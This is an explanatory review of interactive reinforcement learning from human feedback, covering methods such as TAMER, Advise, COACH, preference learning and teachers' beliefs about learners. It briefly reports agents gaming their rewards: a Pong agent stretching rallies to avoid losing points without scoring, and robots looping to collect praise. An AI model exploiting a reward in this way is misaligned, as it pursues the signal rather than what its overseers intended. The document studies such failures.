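In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people watch recorded Pac-Man games and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The learner then played 1,000 games using this fixed set of judgements, with C, the assumed probability that a judgement is correct, set to 0.7. On the harder of two boards, it averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with the human teachers. On the easier board, the averages were 426, 444 and 462.

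The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better than people. It had one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, whereas people could approve of several good ones. So a simulated teacher isn't always an upper limit on what people can do.

Still, all 26 people judged the same recordings of games the experimenters had played, so the player never improved in response to the feedback. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people's standards change as a learner improves. If they do, that would undermine Advise's pooling of early and late signals.

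### Praise for getting better

Knox and colleagues had suspected since 2009 that teachers' standards change. In their example, nobody keeps rewarding a student in the last year of high school for knowing long division. The designers of Cobot had noticed that people gave it less feedback over time even though it was learning what they liked, but people might just have got tired.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that separates the two explanations. Online participants taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. They learned at the start that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route.

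Each dog behaved as described for two walks. On the third walk, every dog took the alright dog's detour, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave for the first step of that detour, on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone was judging the same action in the same place, after the same number of walks.

| The dog had been | Average feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
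| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on the learner's earlier behaviour and punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed clearly from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Fatigue can't explain this, because a tired teacher gives less feedback and doesn't switch from praise to blame. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because it changes with how well the learner has been behaving. Neither a fixed table H(s, a) nor a fixed "right" or "wrong" for each action can represent it.

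They propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's average in that state. The middle row of the table doesn't quite fit this. A dog that had been alright and took the same detour again was repeating its usual behaviour, so the advantage of its first step was zero, yet the average feedback was clearly negative. People seem to have compared the dog's path with the shortest route as well as with its own past behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's history, but weaker evidence that people report the advantage.

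### Feedback in place of the advantage

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", takes the proposal literally. A common family of learning methods, called policy gradient, stores the policy as a set of adjustable numbers θ (theta). After each move, the learner shifts these numbers to make the move more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Normally the learner has to estimate the advantage from experience. In COACH it uses the teacher's signal f instead:

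θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability.

For the robot in cell 3, a single number θ is enough. The probability of going right is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), so θ = 0 means flipping a coin. When the robot goes right, the direction term works out as one minus the probability of going right. Suppose the robot goes right from θ = 0, the teacher gives +1 and the step size α is 1. Then

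θ = 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

and the probability of going right increases from 0.50 to 0.62. A second +1 raises it to 0.71 and a third to 0.76. The same praise has less and less effect because there is less left to change.

If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage on average, this is the standard policy-gradient method. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy then settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. The teacher may also add any amount that depends only on the state, so always being more generous in cell 3 than in cell 2 does no harm on average.

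Reading feedback as advantage also explains some common training habits. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of +5 while the learner always takes the worst action, but −5 once it always takes the best, so the teacher should first praise the middle action and later scold the learner for it. Under TAMER or Advise, this change in feedback seems contradictory. Reading feedback as advantage also explains why teachers give less praise as the learner improves.

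MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot picked a new action every 33 milliseconds. The learner applied each signal to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and to the actions before that with decreasing weight. For ordinary signals of +1 or −1, the weight fell by 5% per step and halved in about half a second. For a special signal of +4, it fell by only 0.01% per step and took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

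The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave the +4 feedback. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours and failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built for. The test shows that an expert can train a real robot quickly this way, but not whether the dog's teachers could. The +4 signal also credits moves made long before it, so a careless teacher could create positive cycles again. Crediting old moves with later praise is mathematically the same as letting the learner look ahead to that praise with a discount factor of 0.9999.

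### What silence means

Cederborg and colleagues found that their teachers were silent about 30% of the time, even though they were willing to comment a great deal. TAMER, Advise and COACH all treat silence as no information. But silence does carry information when it comes from a teacher who normally praises every correct move.

The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on the trainer. Robert Loftin and colleagues found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some punish mistakes and ignore correct actions, and some hardly respond at all. Zhang and colleagues, who summarise this work, add that a trainer's experience with pets and the learner's own responses can affect which strategy the trainer uses. SABL, an algorithm from Loftin's group, estimates how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment and uses that estimate to interpret silence as evidence.

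For example, suppose a move is as likely to be correct as not. If a teacher stays silent after 20% of correct moves and 90% of wrong ones, silence lowers the probability that the move was correct from 0.5 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.18. If the teacher instead stays silent after 90% of correct moves and 20% of wrong ones, silence raises it to 0.82. A learner that mistakes one kind of teacher for the other will draw the wrong conclusion whenever the teacher is silent.

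Designers can instead tell teachers what their silence will mean. Cederborg and colleagues told half of their participants that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence as a sign it could have done better. The learner did worse with the first group's judgements, averaging 371 on the harder board, compared with 410 for the second group and 413 for people given no instructions about silence. The first group probably left many good moves unmarked because they had no need to mark them. Zhang and colleagues report that the learner has to interpret silence as the teachers intended in order to do well.

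### When the praise stops

Suppose the corridor teacher has praised going right in cell 3 until the robot does it reliably. The teacher may then go silent or praise the move less, say with +0.1 instead of +1. In a different task, where the move was only a first approximation of the desired behavior, the teacher may start to scold the robot for it.

| What the teacher does next | TAMER | Advise | COACH |
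|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change | No change |
| Praises faintly | Predicted praise sinks from about 1 towards 0.1 | Counts as one more full vote for the move | The move becomes slightly more likely |
| Scolds the move | Predicted praise drops from 1 to 0, then to −0.5 | Each scolding cancels one earlier praise | A habit of 95% weakens only to 94.8% |

Complete silence does not harm any of these methods, but weak praise can make TAMER abandon a correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case that shows this. They taught the wheeled robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. The single reward was smaller than predicted, so the estimate for staying still fell below the estimate for driving forward.

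Advise avoids this because it ignores the strength of praise. It has trouble with the demanding teacher, though, because it never discards old feedback. If the old move has ten praises and C is 0.8, five scoldings still leave it with a 0.999 probability of being optimal.

With the formula above, COACH is even slower to drop a strong habit, because the direction term is close to zero when the learner almost always takes the action. For their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes the preference for an action directly. In the corridor, with this variant and a step size of 1, one scolding would reduce the probability of a habitual action from 95% to about 87%.

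COACH can also leave the robot making mistakes if the teacher stops giving feedback too soon. Four praises bring the probability of going right to 0.80. If the teacher then stops, the robot keeps going left one time in five, whereas a TAMER learner that has a positive estimate for right and none for left goes right every time. The COACH teacher has to keep watching for mistakes. One scolding for going left would raise the probability of going right to 0.90.

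A teacher who stops praising is most likely to mislead a learner that interprets silence. Suppose the learner has inferred that its teacher is the first kind described above, who is silent after 20% of correct moves and 90% of wrong ones, and it assigns a probability of 0.94 to right being the correct move. The robot goes right, and the teacher, seeing nothing to correct, says nothing. The probability drops to 0.78, and after a second silence to 0.44, so the robot now rates the move as more likely wrong than correct. SABL can make this error because, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, it assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. A learner could avoid the error by expecting less praise as it improves.

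Zhang and colleagues report that when MacGlashan's group tested the algorithms with simulated feedback, whether each one settled on a good policy depended critically on getting the kind of feedback it was built for. That result almost follows from how the algorithms were designed, and it doesn't show which kind people give. People may not give just one kind, since Loftin's trainers followed several strategies and Cederborg's changed theirs when told to. Zhang and colleagues suggest building learners that infer what kind of teacher they have and adapt during training.

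### Deep networks and the position in 2026

The early tests used boards of a few dozen squares or hand-built features. Later work applied the same ideas to raw images with deep neural networks, which have too many parameters to set with a few hundred button presses. According to Zhang and colleagues, Warnell and colleagues got round this in 2018 with Deep TAMER, which they tested on an Atari bowling game. They first trained part of the network to compress the game's images, which requires no teacher. They also stored the feedback so that the learner could train on it repeatedly. Their learners bowled better than the people who had trained them.

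This result is important for evaluative feedback because the teachers could recognise better play than they could produce, but it concerns only one game. Arumugam and colleagues reported in 2019 that a similar approach worked for Deep COACH in Minecraft.

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz developed a deep version of Advise in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*. They trained a network to estimate, from noisy "right" and "wrong" signals, how likely an action is to be correct, and combined its output with an ordinary deep learner. On average, the combined system matched or beat the methods they compared it with. They tested it in simulation, so the result has the same limitation as the original Advise experiments.

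These methods remain a recognised branch of the field. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) includes interactive human shaping among twelve families of methods whose guidance changes during training, and classifies learning from preferences separately. This classification can't show whether TAMER, Advise or COACH would perform as well as current methods. Testing that would require comparing them on the same task with the same amount of the teachers' time, and the bowling and Minecraft results are too old to provide that comparison.

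Bahrpeyma also lists as an open question how quickly guidance can change before the learner becomes unstable. Policy-dependent feedback raises the same problem, because the teacher's standards change whenever the learner's policy does. The proof that COACH converges assumes that the teacher keeps up with these changes and reports the advantage under the learner's current policy.

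## Advice, demonstrations and comparisons

A teacher who gives instructions does not need to track how the learner currently behaves. "Go right" in cell 3 is correct whether the robot flips a coin or always goes right, whereas teachers tend to praise going right less as the robot improves. But the learner can only use the instruction if it already connects the word "right" with one of its actions. Every kind of help beyond "good" and "bad" depends on something the teacher and learner share.

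| What the teacher gives | Example | What the two sides must share |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | "If the dock is to your right, go right" | Terms for situations and names for actions |
| An action | "Go right" | Names for actions, and agreement on which moment the teacher means |
| A demonstration | Driving the robot from cell 3 to the dock | The same information about the situation, and a way to turn the teacher's movements into the learner's actions |
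| A comparison | Picking the shorter of two trips | A recording that shows the teacher everything that matters |

People try to give advice even when the designer has provided no way to do so. The kitchen trainers who rewarded an agent for facing a bowl it had never touched were trying to advise it. Thomaz and Breazeal later added a separate channel for guidance.

### From rules to single actions

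Early advice took the form of rules. In 1996 Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik let an observer write instructions in a simple programming language at any time during training. Their system built each instruction into the neural network that estimated the learner's action values, so later experience could refine the advice.

One rule can cover many situations. In a corridor of fifty cells, "if the dock is to your right, go right" replaces 49 separate instructions. But the teacher has to phrase the rule in terms the learner can check. Krening (2018) points out in *Newtonian Action Advice* that if-then rules and formal command languages require advice that is specific to a state and contains numbers. Someone who would tell a new driver to slow down near the bend has to specify for the learner how many metres count as near.

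To give action advice, a teacher needs only a name for each action. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's definition, the teacher names the action they believe is best in the current state, the learner takes it, and the learning algorithm continues as usual. The learner still learns from the outcome, but doesn't have to find the action by chance.

This simple version takes a lot of repetition. Suppose the corridor robot uses Q-learning, never explores and breaks ties by going left. On the first trip, the teacher has to say "right" in all four cells, and only the last of those moves changes an estimate. On the second trip, the robot goes right in cell 4 by itself but needs help in the other three. The robot needs ten instructions over four trips before it can manage alone, and would need 1,225 in a corridor of fifty cells. If it stored each instruction, it would need only 4 in the short corridor and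 49 in the long one.

### Following advice or letting it fade

The conference version of *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) describes a learner that stores instructions. It obeys an instruction at once and keeps obeying it for a set number of moves, much as a pushed object slides until friction stops it. During those moves, it also saves the instruction for each state it passes through, unless that state already has one, and follows it on later visits. A new instruction for a state replaces the old one. In states without an instruction, the learner acts on its own estimates.

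One experiment used a grid where the agent has to rescue an injured person and reach the exit while avoiding radiation. Each instruction lasted five moves, and a simulated teacher who gave only the instructions "down" and "right" got the agent through in 10 moves on every run.

Persistence can also prolong mistakes. When the simulated teacher offered advice at random on 20% of moves, the agent that followed each piece of advice for five moves started better than one that followed it for a single move, but ended worse. It kept walking into walls because it was still following an old instruction. Krening and Feigh attribute this to the simulated teacher, since a person who saw the problem would quickly correct it.

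Other designs give advice less authority. Krening describes a 2005 system by Maclin and colleagues that penalised the learner for ignoring advice, with a penalty that shrank as the learner gained experience. In a robot soccer system from 2004, the learner could cancel bad advice by learning estimates that offset it. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) mentions a learner that stores advice but relies on it less and less unless the teacher gives new advice.

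Suppose the corridor teacher says "left" in cell 3 by mistake, and the robot otherwise goes right. If the robot always obeys, it goes back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. If it obeys with probability 0.8, a trip takes 12 moves on average instead of 4. If that probability shrinks by a tenth after every trip, the average falls below 5 moves after ten trips.

Letting advice fade makes sense when the task's reward is a better guide than the teacher, but sometimes the teacher is the better guide. In the radiation grid, the 10-move route runs right beside the radiation and scores 102, while a 12-move detour scores 100. A teacher who prefers the detour can get it with four instructions. If those instructions faded, the learner's own estimates would lead it back to the shorter route. Krening and Feigh's agent always follows stored advice because they want people to be able to decide how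 it does a task, even if it earns less reward. A designer therefore has to decide whether to treat advice as a hint about how to earn the reward or as a correction to the reward.

### Do people judge or advise better?

Bignold and colleagues compared feedback on an agent's last action with advice about its next one, using 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The agent had to get a car up a hill by rocking it back and forth. Ten students could say yes or no to the agent's last action, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right next, which it then did. Students had half a second per move, which they could adjust, and stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they got tired.

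The advisers gave help on more than twice as many moves as the judges did, and on nearly twice the share of moves available to them. They were also about twice as accurate, measured by agreement with the known best action.

The difference in accuracy is large and consistent, but the evidence that advisers were more willing to help is weaker. Bignold and colleagues treated any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, and that threshold is one of the p-values they obtained. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were alike.) At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in the number of moves is significant (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of moves is not (p = 0.11).

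They suggest that delay explains the gap in accuracy. Suppose the corridor teacher reacts one move late. "Go right", meant for cell 2, arrives when the robot is in cell 3, where it is still correct. "Bad", meant for a move to the left, arrives after the robot has gone right, so it punishes the move to the right instead. The advisers' errors fit this explanation because they were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

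Several features of the study favoured advice. Everyone heard the solution beforehand, so the advisers always had something correct to say, whereas a person evaluating moves can be useful without knowing the solution. The best action in this task also stays the same for many moves in a row. Finally, the learner applied each evaluation only to its latest move, although Knox and colleagues had proposed a way to spread late feedback over earlier moves long before.

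The only feedback from the simulated teacher in the Advise experiments was "right" or "wrong", so the experiments compared different ways of using evaluative feedback. Bignold and colleagues nevertheless cite them as evidence that agents learn faster from advice than from evaluation.

Their argument based on information is better. An instruction that picks one of eight actions carries three bits, while a yes or no carries at most one. If the learner chooses among the eight at random and only one is correct, the answer carries 0.54 bits on average, because it is "no" seven times out of eight.

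Krening and Feigh had 24 people, none of them experts in machine learning, train both kinds of agent by voice in the radiation grid. Half started with one kind and half with the other. The evaluative agent used Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping. People could praise and criticise it in their own words, and a program sorted their remarks into positive and negative. For the other agent, they said "up", "down", "left" or "right".

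People gave both agents about the same number of inputs (p = 0.26), but the advised agent earned more reward (p < 0.000001) and needed less training time (p < 0.001). People also found it less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, and clearer in how it used their input. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) quotes one participant who felt "powerless to direct future actions" when limited to criticism.

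However, the comparison changed several things at once. The advised agent followed advice immediately, kept following it for several moves and retained what people had told it. Remarks to the evaluative agent were processed by software trained on film reviews, which may have misread some of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for one complete design over another, but it can't show how much of the difference came from giving advice instead of evaluations.

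In Feigh and Krening's second study, another 24 people trained four agents that took the same spoken advice but responded to it differently. One followed each instruction for one move, one followed it for five moves, one followed it only with some probability over five moves, and one waited two seconds before following it for five moves. People found the agent that reliably obeyed for five moves the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most frustrating. The reliable five-move agent also earned more reward than the probabilistic and delayed agents, in less time and with less input. Part of the advantage of advice in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from how promptly and reliably the agent responded.

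### Helping without knowing the algorithm

A learner has to be specially designed to store advice. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) leave the learner unchanged and put a program between it and its environment. A person can use the program to change the actions, states or rewards that pass through it. For example, they might replace the reward with their own judgment, hide confusing details of the state, or keep the learner in a simulation until they think it is ready.

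Changing the learner's action can make it credit the wrong one. Suppose the robot chooses left in cell 4 and the program silently sends "right" instead. The robot docks, receives its reward of 1 and raises its estimate for going left. Abel and colleagues avoid this by refusing the action before it reaches the real environment. The learner receives a large penalty and the same state again, and has to make another choice. In their example, a grid with lava pits, the learner comes to avoid the lava without ever falling in. The program records each refused action, so the person can leave once it has recorded all the dangerous ones.

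The person still has to know which actions to refuse. Suppose their estimate of each action's value is off by at most β. The program then refuses any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The best action is never refused, because errors can lower its estimate by at most β and raise another action's by at most β. An allowed action can be up to 4β worse than the best one, because the rule allows a gap of 2β between their estimates and each estimate can be off by β.

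In cell 3, going right is worth 0.171 more than going left if the robot heads for the dock afterwards. With errors of at most 0.04, the program always rules out going left, because that gap is larger than 4 × 0.04. With errors of up to 0.05, it can fail to rule it out.

Abel and colleagues claim the 4β limit for the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action, and losses add up over a trip. With errors of up to 0.05, left can remain available in every cell of the corridor. A robot that always goes left never docks, so from cell 1 it loses the full 0.729, although 4β is only 0.2. A limit of 4β / (1 − γ) holds for a whole policy, and at γ = 0.9 it is ten times as large as 4β.

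The tests of the method used programs in place of people. In a ball-catching game with a heavy penalty for moving the paddle too fast, an unprotected learner played almost as well as a protected one by the end of 400,000 actions, but its total score over that time was about five times worse. In another test, the program stopped a taxi from dropping its passenger in the wrong place, which helped two quite different learning algorithms.

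This generality is the main benefit. A designer can replace the learning algorithm without redesigning the help, which is useful because researchers often try many algorithms on a hard problem. But the learner can't ask the person questions or account for how the person produces advice. If an action is blocked, it can't tell whether the person refused the action or a wall stopped it. The person also doesn't know what the learner already knows or how it explores, so they can't choose the most useful thing to tell it.

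Refusing actions also requires foresight. Abel and colleagues point out that a slow car can brake just before an obstacle but a fast one can't, so the person has to recognise the danger well before the crash. If there are too many states to list, a program has to learn from the person's refusals which actions are catastrophic, and the person may have to watch for a very long time before the program has enough examples.

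### Imitation

A demonstration supplies a whole series of actions at once. In imitation learning, the learner collects pairs of situations and actions from the demonstration and fits a policy that picks the same actions in the same situations. The learner doesn't need a reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people enjoy showing agents how to behave.

Agents that learn by imitating demonstrations are weak in states that the demonstrator never visited. Someone who always drives in the middle of the lane provides no examples of how to get back from the verge. An imitator that drifts slightly off course reaches a situation unlike its examples, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. A more skilful demonstrator can make this worse by never needing to recover.

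Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on 1% of moves while it is on the demonstrated route, and each mistake takes it off the route, where it gets every move wrong. On a trip of 50 moves, it makes about 11 wrong moves on average, compared with 0.5 if it could recover immediately. On a trip of 100 moves, the average is about 37, so doubling the length more than triples the number of mistakes.

In 2011 Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert names the correct action in each state the learner reaches, and the learner adds those answers to its examples. This covers the missing states, but the expert must advise on situations they might never have got into themselves. Another remedy, used in Human-Agent Transfer, is to treat the demonstration only as a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning.

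Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner can then use that function to work out what to do in new states. But several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Someone who drives from cell 3 to the dock might want to reach the dock, to get away from cell 1 or just to move right.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

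Suppose a teacher compares two recorded clips, A and B. The learner's reward model assigns a predicted reward to each move, and R(A) is the total for clip A. The usual assumption is that people choose according to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The probability is 0.5 if the totals are equal and approaches 1 as A's total rises further above B's. Under this formula, people therefore make more mistakes when the clips are nearly equally good.

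Suppose the model currently predicts a reward of −1 for every move in the corridor. The trip 3-4-5 then totals −2 and the trip 3-2-3-4-5 totals −4, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the shorter trip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4 + 2)) = 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's actual choice more probable. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the other trip, so it is about seven times as large if the person picks the longer trip (0.88) as if they pick the shorter one (0.12).

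Only the difference between the totals matters, so if both clips always contain the same number of moves, adding 5 to the predicted reward for every move leaves every probability unchanged. But a robot that receives +4 per move instead of −1 earns the most by never docking, because docking ends the reward. The comparisons can't rule out such a shift, so the designer has to set the level of the reward in some other way or keep the task from ending.

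Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced this approach to deep networks in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While the learner practised, people compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two. A neural network learned from their choices to predict reward, and the learner trained on those predictions. The researchers taught learners to play Atari games and control simulated robots without the usual score, using comparisons that covered less than 1% of the learners' experience. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

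The comparisons had to continue as the learner improved. When the researchers trained the reward model only on early behaviour, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies. It had found behaviour that earned a high predicted reward but that nobody wanted, like the robot that collects praise between cells 3 and 4. New comparisons let people reject such behaviour once the learner has discovered it. Developers later used the same formula to train language models.

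### Rating one clip at a time

A comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other, or whether both are terrible. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) therefore uses ratings, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The method takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the ratings. If the model swaps the "bad" and "neutral" clips but ranks the "good" one correctly, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. Only the order of the ratings matters, so the step from "bad" to "neutral" needn't equal the step from "neutral" to "good".

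In tests with simulated teachers, this method ended with higher scores than three comparison-based methods and an older rating method in four of six robot tasks. Each method received the same number of judgements, although a person would have to watch two clips for every comparison. Simulated teachers are a poor substitute for people here. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the comparison-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024 on people other than themselves.

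In another study with eight people, seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot hopping. Participants chose their own rating scales, with 4 to 12 classes. Unlike a simulated teacher, they often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar task rewards.

Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that ratings capture preferences that the task's reward misses. That is possible, but people may also have rated inconsistently or changed their standards during the session. The instructions could have contributed too, because they told participants to favour slow, controlled movements and staying close to the target. Having people rate the same clips twice would help separate preference from inconsistency. Six of the eight participants had expertise in machine learning, reinforcement learning or artificial intelligence, so they may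 not rate as other people would.

With 100 ratings from each person, the new method clearly outperformed the older rating method. The hopping robot, for example, averaged 1,410 with the new method and 724 with the older one. But these scores measure the task's own reward. If people's ratings express something this reward misses, a higher score can't establish that the robot moved as they wanted. To check, the researchers would have to show the trained robots to the people who rated the clips.

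## What teachers believe about the agent they are teaching

A teacher who rates, advises or demonstrates has to guess what the learner still needs. The guess comes from the teacher's mental model, meaning their beliefs about what the learner knows, wants and can learn. People who complain that learning agents are opaque think this model is often wrong. Their argument has four steps:

1. Useful feedback depends on what the learner already knows.
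2. The teacher sees only what the learner does.
3. The same behaviour fits different states of learning.
4. Teachers therefore often give feedback that doesn't suit the learner.

The same behaviour can hide different states of learning. Suppose a teacher leads two Q-learning robots straight from cell 1 of the corridor to the dock, the first 4 times and the second 100 times. Left alone, both robots now go right in every cell, but the estimate for going right in cell 1 is only 0.046 in the first robot and about 0.729 in the second. If the teacher then mistakenly presses "bad" as each robot leaves cell 1, taking 0.5 off the reward, the estimates fall to −0.11 and 0.48. Neither robot has ever tried going left, so that estimate is still 0. On its next trip, the first robot goes left and pushes against the wall, while the second still goes to the dock.

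Learning can also happen without any visible change. Suppose an untrained robot, which chooses at random between equal estimates, reaches the dock once. It has now learned what to do in cell 4. On its next trip, it still wanders around cells 1 to 3 for an average of 12 moves, as it would have before, then reaches cell 4 and docks at once.

The rest of the argument is less secure. Useful feedback depends on what the learner knows under some methods but not others, since "go right" is correct advice for any robot in the corridor, whatever it knows. Teachers also see more than one trip, and may be able to infer a good deal about what the robot knows from how its behaviour changes. Whether they often get it wrong would have to be tested with real teachers.

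### Teaching Sophie to bake

The simulated kitchen from earlier sections is a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach its character, a virtual robot called Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1.

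Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning. People could drag a bar with the mouse at any time to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to make the reward about that object. The instructions said they could only give feedback, not tell Sophie what to do. All but one of the 18 people succeeded, though according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, their strategies greatly affected how long it took.

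On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons for this bias towards praise. Some participants said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped punishing because it seemed to have no effect. When a Q-learner receives −1, it lowers an estimate, but its behaviour may not change until it next reaches the same state. A teacher who expects an immediate reaction could easily conclude that Sophie doesn't respond to punishment.

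People also misunderstood the object clicks. For 8 of the 18 people, fewer than half of their object clicks were on the object Sophie had last used. Many were requests to use an object next, like the rewards for an empty bowl described earlier. The algorithm ignored which object people had clicked and applied the reward as usual, so a request for the bowl could reinforce whatever Sophie had just done.

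However, people corrected some of these beliefs over time. Many clicked on objects at first but did so less by the end, and said in interviews that it "did not seem to be working", which was true. They also gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, and think people realised that their rewards were working after all, even without an immediate response. Many participants described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements, which is a fair description of how a Q-learner looks from outside.

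The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from the interviews, and people may instead have found more to reward as Sophie improved. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people. But if Thomaz and colleagues are right, the teachers were a little too late in working out how Sophie learned, because Q-learning benefits most from rewards early in training.

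Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the learner based on this study: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour such as gaze that shows what the learner is about to do, and a visible response to errors. They then built a version of Sophie that could use guidance about future actions as well as reward for past ones. Teachers could now point Sophie towards an object, as they had mistakenly believed they already could, so that belief no longer needed correcting. In a follow-up also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) report that this version brought significant improvements on several measures in a second user study.

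### Watching robots learn

In Sophie's Kitchen, the researchers had to infer much of what people believed from the rewards they gave, and those rewards also changed Sophie's behaviour. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied people's beliefs without this influence by asking them to watch a learner rather than teach it. They first interviewed nine people, who thought aloud while watching recordings of a Q-learning agent trying to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The researchers sorted the participants' remarks into four main themes.

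| Theme | What observers thought | What a Q-learner of this kind has |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | It wants to understand its surroundings | A reward to accumulate |
| Knowledge | It remembers which tiles are dangerous | A number for each action on each tile |
| Decision making | It follows a system or weighs up its options | A rule that usually picks the highest number |
| Learning mechanisms | It connects actions with situations | A correction to one number after each move |

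Some of these beliefs are roughly right. A low number for stepping towards a hole has much the same effect as remembering the hole. Other beliefs are wrong in ways that could affect teaching. One observer thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety.

In the second study, 34 people recruited online watched two robots. A cleaning robot on a grid of 64 tiles had to clean up two patches of dirt and leave without breaking any vases, and a robot arm had to push a box of medicine across a table towards a patient. The researchers cut the recording of each robot's training into early, middle and late clips. After each clip, people estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and answered an open question on each of the four themes, which produced 816 answers.

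People's estimates of progress rose over time for both robots. They also rated the cleaning robot as learning faster at first and the arm as learning faster later, which matched the rewards the robots had collected. This reversal is better evidence that the ratings tracked actual learning than the overall rise is, because anyone who watches a robot's training expects improvement.

The evidence for the four themes is weaker. People rated all four as relevant, but the questionnaire had asked about each one, so the ratings can't show that people would have thought of the themes unprompted. The interviewees raised them more freely, but the interviewer had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have encouraged people to treat the agent as human.

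### Three ways to misread a learner

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined these answers for mistakes and found that observers often took exploration for a failure to learn, with remarks such as "The robot is not learning here at all". Someone watching the corridor robot's second trip would probably say the same about the first 12 moves.

Observers also overlooked gradual improvement. When the robot made another error on its third attempt, one observer concluded that its knowledge had vanished. Another attributed a success to an accidental movement. Some thought the robot had the wrong priorities, such as caring so much about avoiding furniture that it got stuck.

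Hilpert and colleagues illustrate these misreadings with quotations but do not count them, so it is hard to know how common they were. Some of the remarks are partly correct. An exploring robot does choose some moves at random, but the mistake is to conclude that it learns nothing from them. The recordings showed only one in every 500 of the cleaning robot's practice trips, which made gradual improvement especially hard to see. A teacher who watched every trip might notice more, unless boredom made them less attentive.

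Hilpert and colleagues think observers equate learning with visible success, which may explain how people judged progress so well and still misunderstood the learning. The 2025 study measured the robots' progress by the reward they collected, which is largely visible success, so people who judged only by success would have done well. Observers missed the changes in the estimates in a robot's table, which can happen long before its success rate changes. *Grounding Insight* proposes a signal that tells the teacher when those estimates are changing.

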